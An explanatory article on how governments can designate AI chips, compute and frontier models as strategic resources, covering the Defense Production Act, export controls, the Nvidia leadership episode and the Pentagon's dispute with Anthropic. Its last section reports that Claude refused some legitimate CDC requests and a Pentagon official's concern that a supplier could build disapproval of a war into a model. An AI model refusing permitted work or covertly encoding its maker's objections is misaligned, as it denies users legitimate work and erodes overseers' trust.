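# Government designation of AI chips and frontier model access as strategic resources in a crisis

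## What it means to designate AI chips or model access as strategic

Governments have long held special powers over goods that a country cannot easily do without in a war or disaster, such as steel, fuel, grain and vaccines. In the 2020s, several began to use such powers over artificial intelligence (AI). These powers apply to AI chips (processors specialised for training and running AI models) and the memory chips they depend on, compute (the processing capacity available for that work), and frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Designation is an official act that classes a good, service or company as vital to security, which gives the government special legal powers. Officials can then decide who receives the chips or may use a model, and can sometimes overrule the company's managers. Designation also affects staff, because a government that cannot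 do without a factory or model has a reason to care whether the people there strike, complain to a regulator or fall out with their board.

### Why chips, compute and models run short

AI chip production depends on very few companies. Nvidia, the American firm behind the best-known AI chips, designs them, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the memory for AI chips.

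The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explained in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) why chip supply cannot grow quickly. Chip plants must be kept nearly free of dust, and a new one takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Chipmakers had also lost money on earlier gluts, so TSMC and the big memory firms invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, just as demand from AI companies took off. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data, uses three to four times as many silicon wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and laptops. Electricity was the usual obstacle to more compute in 2024 and 2025, but CNAS concluded that chips had taken its place by 2026. Long contracts tie up so much of the output that a latecomer may find no extra capacity at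 any price.

In May, CNAS expected the shortage to last at least until the end of 2026, but memory makers now give much later dates. Samsung said in October that customers had already taken its entire 2027 output of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, and that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and persist in 2028, as the Russian outlet CNews reported in *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). SK Hynix expects shortages through 2030 and has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. AI data centres will take about 70 percent of the world's working memory this year, according to a projection in Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in June that demand had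 outstripped supply, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, and the company said so again in October. The shortage in packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, had seemed to CNAS to be easing. But by autumn TSMC was reportedly considering raising its packaging prices by up to 20 percent, and some of the tools were taking eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

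Most of these forecasts come from companies that profit when customers panic and sign long contracts. Rental prices are better evidence because they show what buyers pay. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, but Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that the hourly cost of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023, on a one-year contract has risen 60 percent in a year.

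The chip shortage is real as of late 2026, but there are signs that it could turn. Brokers told The Information that some start-ups may have committed to more servers than they can use (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*). TSMC has sent specialists to the United States to check whether the data centres that want its chips are being built and have power, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews (*TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*). The consultancy Gartner expects 80 percent of specialist AI data-centre operators to fail or be bought in the coming years, as reported by onvista (*TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick*, 2026). A legal power that officials justify by scarcity may therefore outlast the scarcity.

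The most obvious crisis is a blockade or war around Taiwan, which would cut the supply of AI chips at its narrowest point. Demand could also jump. In *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), an opinion piece for The Hill reposted by the aggregator QOSHE, US Space Force major Katherine Carroll writes that in a conflict the armed forces would have to retrain their models as conditions changed. Retraining can take thousands of chips, and secret work is allowed to run only in government-controlled data centres. She proposes contracts signed in advance, so that the government would not need to compel companies to help. Her model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which the military can call on commercial airliners in an emergency.

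Chip prices in China already give some idea of the effect of a cut-off. US rules keep Nvidia's B300 chips out of the country, where a rack reportedly sold for $2.8 million, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

Frontier models are scarce for different reasons. Only a few companies can build one, they closely guard the finished model because it is a file that is easy to copy, and running it for millions of users takes a lot of compute. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tightened its customers' usage limits at peak hours in March 2026 to cope with demand. Law can also make a model scarce overnight. For 18 days in June 2026, two of the most capable American models were unavailable worldwide because of the US government (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between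 Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip supply, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe (The Star, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*).

### Calling something strategic, and designating it

Politicians and analysts often call chips "strategic." CNAS does so repeatedly in advising Washington to send scarce chips to allies before rivals. The word alone imposes no legal duty on companies, even when a president uses it. A useful test of a designation is whether it legally bars a supplier from doing something it could do before, which a speech alone does not.

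A US Commerce Department rule on AI chip exports took effect on 19 November 2026. US export law sorts goods by control number, and the most advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and 4A090. Under the new rule, as the law firm Holland & Knight describes it in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chips with those numbers need a licence to go to countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, with some exceptions. They need one anywhere in the world if the buyer is a data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with Chinese parents. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*, the department said it wanted to stop Chinese firms from remotely using chips they cannot buy. The control numbers are a legal designation, so an exporter who ignores them breaks the law.

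The same rule removed a control number for the weights of advanced models (the learned values that make up a trained model). The Biden administration had created the number in January 2025 as part of a broader regulation, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. A designation can therefore exist on paper without restricting anyone.

Officials can use a legal power as a threat without issuing a formal order. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence, as a way to get Nvidia's board to take back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The act does not explicitly let a president choose a company's chief executive, as Tom's Hardware noted in *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*.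 One administration official told the Post that it could still serve as a warning, because the government could make Nvidia shift production to military projects. A Pentagon official denied that the conversations happened, and a person familiar with the board's thinking said the directors had not felt threatened; Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays both statements. If the Post is right, officials saw a use for the act as a threat, and a list of formal orders would miss the episode.

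### Six things a government can do

The legal scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman argue in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War* that states conduct much of their competition over chips through law, and that each state's constitution and institutions determine which tools it uses. They focus on subsidies, export controls and limits on foreign investment, but governments have additional coercive tools in a crisis.

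- Buy first. A government places a priority order, which the supplier must accept and fill ahead of its other customers. Think of a bakery that has to hand the hospital its forty loaves before serving the queue: the hospital pays, and the queue waits.
- Ration. An allocation fixes how much each user may have, as petrol coupons once gave every household so many litres a week. Applied to compute, it might give the army and the weather service a fixed share of a data centre and leave an AI company to train its next model later.
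- Restrict who may use. A pharmacist hands over certain medicines only against a prescription, however full the shelf. Export controls do the same with a licence, which the seller must hold before goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or foreign nationals.
- Exclude a supplier. A town council strikes a caterer off its list and every school kitchen has to stop ordering from it, though the caterer may still cook for weddings. The American version is the supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier endangers government systems.
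- Take control of a company's decisions. When a care home fails its residents, a court may put in an administrator who runs it while the owners keep their title. A government can likewise veto a sale, remove a director or forbid a firm to move its machines abroad.
- Suspend a strike. Bus drivers return to their routes for a fixed period while a mediator works on the quarrel, and if that fails they may walk out again. South Korea's labour minister can impose 30 days of this, and an American court up to 80.

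These measures overlap. A large enough priority order in effect rations supply to all other customers, and a threat of exclusion can change a company's decisions as surely as appointing an administrator could.

### Which powers wait for an emergency

Governments can use some of these powers only after declaring an emergency. A US president must declare a national emergency over a foreign threat before blocking foreign transactions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The European Union's Chips Act, as adopted in 2023, allows priority orders only after the member states' governments activate a formal crisis stage.

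An American priority order under the Defense Production Act requires a presidential judgement that it serves the national defence, but no declared emergency. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have stretched the term "national defence" to turn the act into a general-purpose tool. Cato dislikes intervention on principle, but Grabow is right that the law does not require a war. Export licensing operates in ordinary times as well as in crises, and agencies can exclude a supplier on a finding about that supplier alone. Strike suspensions fall somewhere in the middle. The American injunction depends on the danger a particular strike poses to national health or safety, and the Korean power also depends on the dispute itself, not on a nationwide state of emergency.

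A declared emergency is public, and in the United States it lapses after a year unless the president renews it. A designated firm may instead face an export control number or a contract exclusion, which can take effect with a few days' notice and stay in place indefinitely.

### What happens inside the firm

Designation could affect three kinds of conduct. The first is collective action by staff, including strikes, bargaining, walkouts and petitions against a contract. The second is reporting wrongdoing to the board, a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. The third is disputes over who runs the company, what it sells and to whom. Such disputes are ordinary, and scarcity causes more of them. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the researcher Noam Shazeer; less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and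 he soon left for OpenAI, Hindustan Times reports. If the government had been allocating compute, that decision might not have been Google's to make.

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful conduct because they fear the consequences. If a minister suspends a strike, workers who stay at their machines are only obeying the order. The suspension has a chilling effect if they also drop the petition, the overtime refusal and the meeting about next year's pay, all of them still legal, because nobody is sure where the ban ends.

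Penalties work similarly, often indirectly. A firm that faces fines or the loss of federal contracts may discipline staff for things that no statute forbids. Under secrecy rules, an engineer who suspects that a classified order is unlawful may not know its terms, which colleagues she can ask, or who is cleared to hear her complaint. US export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a designation could lock an engineer on a visa out of code she wrote. People also keep quiet without any official involvement, because they worry about a future security clearance or about colleagues' disapproval when the company is supposed to be helping to win a war.

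A chilling effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do. A year without complaints may mean that people are afraid or that the company is well run. Courts are wary for the same reason. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that people who said an Army surveillance programme had deterred them from political activity could not sue on that ground alone; they needed a more concrete harm. Better evidence comes from cases where people stopped doing something soon after a designation and say why, while people at similar firms nearby kept doing it.

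Designation might also have the opposite effect, giving workers and firms more leverage. Samsung's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 passed 100 trillion won, or more than a trillion won (about $750 million) a day. A memory plant that has already sold next year's output has little spare capacity to make up lost production, so each day of a stoppage costs more than it would when demand is weak, and the workers know this. Researchers for whom rivals will pay billions can leave. TSMC reportedly turned down Nvidia's request for more capacity, and a government that depends on a single supplier may hesitate to punish it. If the Post's account of Nvidia is right, the company's importance to national security was an argument for restoring its chief executive.

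It is uncertain how much of this leverage workers keep when a minister can suspend their strike. A stoppage that would do more harm strengthens the workers' bargaining position, but it also strengthens the minister's case for suspension. The threat of suspension affects the negotiation from the first day, because an employer who expects the minister to step in has less reason to settle.

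## Nvidia and the Defense Production Act: how the United States could claim AI chips

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law an American president would most likely use to put the government first in line for AI chips. Congress passed it early in the Korean War, with steel and tanks in mind. By 2021 it had been renewed more than 50 times and extended to public health and critical infrastructure (Baker, 2021, *A DPA for the 21st Century*, Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University).

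Three of the Act's seven original parts, called titles, remain. Title I covers priority orders and allocation. Title III lets the government build up industrial capacity through loans, subsidies and purchases. Title VII contains the definitions, a power to demand information from companies, and the rules for reviewing foreign takeovers. Congress let the other four titles, which included powers to requisition property and settle labour disputes, expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

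Most use of the Defense Production Act is routine, such as the priority ratings the Pentagon attaches to about 300,000 contracts a year. Baker thinks the Act does not deserve its reputation as a law for seizing factories.

### How a priority order works

Under section 101(a), the president may require companies to put contracts that he considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all their other work. He may also require any company able to perform such a contract to accept it. The section exempts employment contracts, so the president can use it to make Nvidia deliver chips but not to make an engineer work on them.

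Under the Commerce Department's regulations (15 CFR part 700), a rated order must include a priority rating, an authorised signature, a statement that the regulations apply and a specific delivery date, so "as soon as possible" is not acceptable. The rating is either DO or DX, followed by a programme code such as A7 for military electronics. DO orders take precedence over ordinary commercial orders, and DX orders over both. Only the defence secretary or the deputy secretary can approve a DX rating, according to Baker.

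Suppliers pass the rating down the chain. If the Pentagon places a DO order for AI servers, the server maker must put the same rating on its order to Nvidia, and Nvidia must put it on its own order for memory chips from Micron.

A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. In a disaster, the order can shorten the deadline to as little as six hours. The supplier may refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, if it does not supply the item, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years. It must reject a delivery date that it cannot meet or that would delay rated orders of equal or higher rank it has already accepted. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not refuse an order because it has sold out to commercial customers.

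Baker found the law unclear on how far the duty to accept new contracts goes. The phrase "performance under contracts" might cover only existing contracts, while government websites have implied that companies must make products they do not normally sell. In the pandemic, officials settled such questions case by case, and General Motors and Ford made ventilators in partnership with firms that knew how to make them. The ambiguity matters less for Nvidia, because the government would presumably order chips that Nvidia already sells.

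The supplier may not charge the government more than it charges others for a comparable order. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable under the Act by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a company of Nvidia's size, but the prison term might worry its executives. A federal court can also order the company to comply.

Customers whose chips arrive late because of a government order have little recourse against the supplier. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from damages for anything that results from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned a large damages award to an airline whose jets had arrived late because the manufacturer had put Vietnam War work first. The court accepted that informal Pentagon pressure,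 as well as formal rated orders, could excuse the delay.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A supplier can make 100,000 accelerators in a 13-week quarter and has promised all of them: 60,000 to a cloud company, 25,000 to an AI developer, and 15,000 to universities and small firms. On the first day of the quarter, it receives a DO-rated order from the Pentagon for 20,000, due by the last day.

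The supplier sells this chip and can make 20,000 in time, so it has no ground for refusal. Because it has no spare output, it must divert chips from its commercial customers, including chips already packed for them if necessary. The regulations do not specify which customers should wait, but American commercial law generally requires a seller in this position to divide what is left in a fair and reasonable way. One fair way is to cut every commercial customer's deliveries by the same proportion, here a fifth.

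| Customer | Promised | Delivered this quarter | Pushed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Cloud company | 60,000 | 48,000 | 12,000 |
| AI developer | 25,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Universities and small firms | 15,000 | 12,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 |

At a hypothetical price of $30,000 each, the Pentagon pays $600 million for 20,000 chips. The supplier's revenue for the quarter does not change, but other customers get their chips late. If the next quarter is also sold out, delivering those 20,000 late chips delays other orders, and the whole queue runs about two and a half weeks behind until the supplier has spare capacity.

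If the supplier has already accepted DO orders for 90,000 of the chips, it could deliver only 10,000 to the new buyer on time, so it would have to reject the requested delivery date and offer a later one. If the new order were rated DX, it would take priority, and some of the earlier DO buyers would wait instead.

If the supplier's workers strike for two weeks in the middle of the quarter, the supplier loses about 15,400 chips. The Pentagon still gets its 20,000, because the supplier must fill the rated order first. Commercial customers get about 64,600 chips instead of 80,000. The workers have broken no rule, since the order binds the company, not them. A priority order can therefore protect the government from a short strike, which weakens its case for stopping one. It no longer does so if the strike lasts long enough to delay the rated chips.

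### Rationing under the Act

The regulations provide for allocation by set-asides, directives and allotments. A set-aside requires a supplier to reserve capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. A directive orders a company to do something, such as switch a production line from gaming chips to AI chips, or to stop doing something. An allotment caps the quantity available for a particular programme or use, and could limit how many chips go to training commercial models.

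Officials may use allocation only when priority orders would not meet defence needs, or would severely disrupt the normal economy for a long time. They must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers.

Section 101(b) of the Act also requires the president to make two findings before the government controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defence needs without disrupting the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship.

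Experts differ on when these findings apply. In *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, treats them as a condition for any use of Title I. Baker applies them only to control of the general civilian market, which is closer to the Act's wording. This narrower reading also fits practice better, since a president does not make a finding for each of 300,000 rated contracts a year. Under it, an order for the 20,000 chips in the example would probably not require the findings, while an order for most of every supplier's output probably would. The Act has produced very little litigation, and nobody knows where a court would draw the line.

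A president who wanted to ration chips could easily describe them as scarce, but finding out who has them would be harder. Section 705 of the Act lets the government survey companies and subpoena their records, though Baker noted in 2021 that the Commerce Department had not published an assessment of the AI industry since 1994.

Officials have almost no recent experience with allocation. Baker found no apparent use of the power since the Korean War except a program that reserves civilian aircraft. However, in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in a rule that barred exports of certain masks and gloves without the agency's approval. A similar rule for AI chips would work as an export ban without using the export-control system.

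### Chips made abroad

Nvidia is an American company, so a priority order binds it and can move the Pentagon ahead of its other customers. TSMC's factories in Taiwan and the South Korean memory plants are outside American jurisdiction, so the order cannot make TSMC serve Nvidia first or produce more.

The Pentagon has non-binding arrangements with several allies, including Japan and South Korea, under which companies there can volunteer to put American defence orders first. TSMC's factories in Arizona are subject to American law, and in October 2025 TSMC and Nvidia showed the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. At the time, such wafers still had to be sent to Taiwan for advanced packaging, so a priority order in Arizona would not have produced a finished chip.

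If a blockade cut off Taiwan, the government could claim only chips already in the United States, most of which would be running in data centres. Power over computing services would then be more useful. Title I covers services as well as goods, and Baker suggests that in a crisis the government could claim priority on cloud computing. It could also route energy to data centres under a separate provision, section 101(c), which requires its own presidential findings. The government used this provision to direct energy sales during the California energy crisis of 2000 and 2001.

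A company that rents out computing time would have to accept a rated order for it. A company that used its data centres only for its own models, and had sold no computing time for two years, could refuse under the own-use exception. An AI developer that rents out part of a data centre must accept rated orders up to the amount of computing time it has sold.

Title III could reduce dependence on foreign factories. It allows loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases, and Baker proposed using it to expand American production of chips and chipmaking equipment. Because a chip plant takes years to build, this support would help only if it came long before the crisis.

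### Whether the Act is in force

As of 1 December 2026 the Act is in force, but its main powers expire on 11 December unless Congress acts again. They lapsed once before, on 30 September 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone judged in *Defense Production Act Lapse* that the lapse probably affected government contractors most widely through rated orders.

Congress revived the powers in November 2025 until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). On 2 September 2026 President Trump signed a stopgap spending law that also extended a range of expiring programmes (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The clause on the Act moves its expiry date from 30 September to 11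 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

The House version of the next defence bill includes a longer renewal of the Act, through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, but it passed by only four votes. In mid-November, after Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

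The House Financial Services Committee has approved a separate bill, H.R. 7688, 41–0. It would extend the Act to September 2031 but allow Title I orders only in response to a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would partly address Grabow's complaint about the Act's widening use. It would also bar the Pentagon from routinely using rated orders unless the president tied each use to a declared emergency.

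Some provisions of the Defense Production Act have no expiry date, including the protection from customers' lawsuits and a section on voluntary agreements between companies and the government. Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act also lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces. President George H.W. Bush relied on this power in January 1991, just before the Gulf War, when the Defense Production Act had lapsed. A lapse would therefore hinder the military less than civilian agencies.

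### A public cloud and a compute reserve

*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that the government could build a public cloud by buying AI chips under Title III of the Act and using a Title I priority order to get them ahead of other buyers. Researchers and public bodies could then use that cloud without depending on the few large companies that dominate the market.

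Before buying the chips, the president would have to find that they were essential to national defence, that industry would not otherwise supply enough, and that buying them was the most practical solution. Purchases above $50 million normally also need congressional approval. The president can waive the findings and the approval in a national emergency, or if he determines that a shortfall would severely impair national defence. Dodge notes that presidents often do so.

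Dodge's legal argument is strongest on the definition of national defence, which has included the protection of critical infrastructure since 2003. The federal government counts information technology, including cloud computing, as critical infrastructure. The claim that a general research cloud meets a defence need is weaker, particularly if the cloud's main purpose is to increase competition. But President Biden used Title I for baby formula in 2022, which shows how far a president can stretch the definition when nobody objects.

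Money would limit the plan more than the law would. Congress put $588 million into the Act's fund for 2024, enough to buy about 19,600 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings, networks or electricity. That is about the size of the order in the worked example. The Pentagon has since asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for the 2027 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service, with munitions, minerals and chemicals among the largest items. Each chip the government took would also come from another buyer. Dodge cites a warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that this buyer might be a maker of lifesaving medical equipment.

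In an article reposted by QOSHE, Major Katherine Carroll proposes a compute reserve that would use chips private companies already own. In an emergency, the military would temporarily run classified work in commercial data centres, using software to keep it separate from other users' work. She notes that Google Cloud already protects sensitive but unclassified government data this way. She argues against stockpiling chips in secure military data centres because they might sit idle between crises and push up prices for everyone else.

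Her model, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, works because airlines that commit aircraft to the reserve gain access to the government's peacetime transport business. The military has activated the fleet only in 1990, 2003 and 2021. A compute reserve would need a similar incentive, and cloud companies with more customers than capacity may want a lot in return. The Act's section on voluntary agreements might provide a legal basis. Trump used that section in June 2026 to bring arms makers together over munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

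Carroll admits that software controls are not foolproof. Military data centres for classified work employ only US citizens, while commercial ones may employ foreign nationals. If the reserve were activated, the operator might bar some technicians from their usual work overnight, or ask them to maintain machines without telling them what the machines were for. The agreements would have to settle in advance what happens to these technicians and where they could take a complaint.

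### Jensen Huang's resignation and return

In November 2026 the Act became part of a dispute over who should run Nvidia. Huang resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November over an extramarital affair that had raised security questions. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the following days, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back, but six days later it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

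President Trump had lobbied the directors himself and later said he had "convinced them". Vice President JD Vance told the directors that officials saw no sign of criminal conduct by Huang and did not regard him as a security risk, according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that several influential Silicon Valley figures had lobbied Trump and Vance on Huang's behalf.

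The Washington Post, citing three anonymous people, reported on 25 November that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, were among the officials who had discussed using the Act as leverage during the weekend before the vote. The Pentagon denies the report. It is unclear from the sources' account, as relayed by Attack of the Fanboy, whether the idea ever reached Trump, Vance or Nvidia.

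The board gave a different reason for its decision, saying that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that Huang's return posed no security risk. The company said it would continue investigating whether a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang.

The president's lobbying is not in dispute, since he described it himself. The Act's role is much less certain, and the evidence does not show that it changed any director's vote. A trillion-dollar fall in the company's value gave the board a separate reason to reconsider. Senators from both parties still want to know which officials advised the board and what they said. Huang is due to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

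Little has been published about what Nvidia's staff wanted, beyond Cook's description of the applause when Huang walked back into headquarters. American labour law protects ordinary employees who act together over pay and working conditions. It gives weaker protection to a petition about who should be chief executive, unless the petitioners can show that the choice affects their own working conditions. The Defense Production Act would not change this, because a priority order binds the company, not its staff.

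The president's involvement could still discourage staff from speaking up. A group of Nvidia directors oversees the company's compliance with trade rules, and an employee with a concern about chip sales might now have to raise it under a chief executive whose return the president personally arranged. There is no evidence so far that anyone has kept quiet for this reason.

### Whether the Act could lawfully settle a leadership dispute

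The Act gives the president no express power to choose a chief executive, and it excludes employment contracts, including a chief executive's, from section 101(a). Its provision for recruiting talented executives brings them into government service. An order telling Nvidia to rehire Huang would almost certainly fail in court.

The Post described a less direct threat, to shift Nvidia's production to military work. The regulations do not allow rated orders for more goods than the buyer needs, or for delivery earlier than the buyer needs them. An order placed to punish the board would therefore be unlawful if the military had no use for the chips. A court might also question the government's stated reason for the order. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the government's stated reason for it was contrived.

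The Pentagon has a plausible need for AI chips. Hegseth called in early 2026 for an "AI-first" military, and the Defense Production Act leaves the president to judge what national defence requires. If officials had planned to buy 50,000 chips anyway, a court would be reluctant to cancel the order only because it arrived during a quarrel with Nvidia's board.

Bill Greenwalt, an expert on the Act at the conservative American Enterprise Institute, told the Post that the law does not support tying Nvidia up in government contracts. He thought export controls would be more effective, and he is probably right that they give the government more leverage. Under the Act the Pentagon has to pay for the chips it takes, so carrying out a large enough threat would cost it billions of dollars, and Nvidia would keep much of its revenue. Refusing an export licence costs the government almost nothing, and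 the November export rule had just expanded the licence requirement.

Licensing records published on 19 November also show how much business depends on official approval. Lau and colleagues report that by May the department had cleared nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. Those approvals gave the department less leverage than the number suggests, since none of the chips had shipped by May and Nvidia later stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Using export controls to settle a boardroom dispute would raise the same problem of motive as using the Act.

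An informal threat is also hard to challenge. If the Pentagon had placed a rated order, Nvidia could have asked a federal court to block it. No order exists, so a court has nothing to cancel, and the company has no wish to sue over a decision it says it made freely. Shareholders who objected to Huang's return could sue the directors. The directors would struggle to invoke the Act's protection from lawsuits, because that protection covers compliance with a government order and nobody ordered them to rehire him.

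## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models

In February 2026, nine months before the episode at Nvidia, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal weapons that operate without human control. Hegseth never carried out the threat and instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets agencies exclude it from contracts. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the designation, and the litigation was still open in late November.

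### How a contract term became a dispute

Most of the documented history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon moved to Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

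Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two limits existed only as contract terms. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy because it cannot see what the military types into Claude, or change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon has installed it.

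In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services. His memorandum gave officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language to the contracts, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*.

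Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft contract language by email from December until early March. Lin describes the emails as respectful. Public statements were sharper. Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

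### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

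At 3:47 p.m. that Friday, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency in a Truth Social post to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

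Civilian agencies, including the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs, began ending their use of Claude that day and over the following week.

Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff in a memo, later published by The Information, that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement was "safety theater". Rozenshtein wrote that other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

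Anthropic received the formal notices, issued under two different statutes, on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close", but they never signed it.

### The reasons each side gave

The Pentagon's central argument is that Congress and the Constitution already limit what the military may do, and that a supplier whose contract adds further limits gains a veto that voters never gave it. Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in the prohibited uses. In a statement quoted by the radio station WFMD, he called mass surveillance of Americans illegal and said the Pentagon did not want weapons that operate without human involvement.

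The Pentagon also doubted that Claude would follow instructions in an emergency. In 2025 the model had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and officials feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem, but the incident is still fair evidence that a model's training can interfere with legitimate government work.

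In a memo of 2 March, Michael added that nobody can fully inspect a model, so a supplier that disapproved of a war could build its disapproval into the next version. He also wrote that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press during the negotiations, and that one of its executives had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

Michael made a simpler case in a November television interview, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and the companies in the Pentagon's supply chain develop weapons. The restrictions in Anthropic's final negotiating position were narrower. Michael may have meant its stricter policy for commercial customers, which could bind a contractor that buys Claude on ordinary terms.

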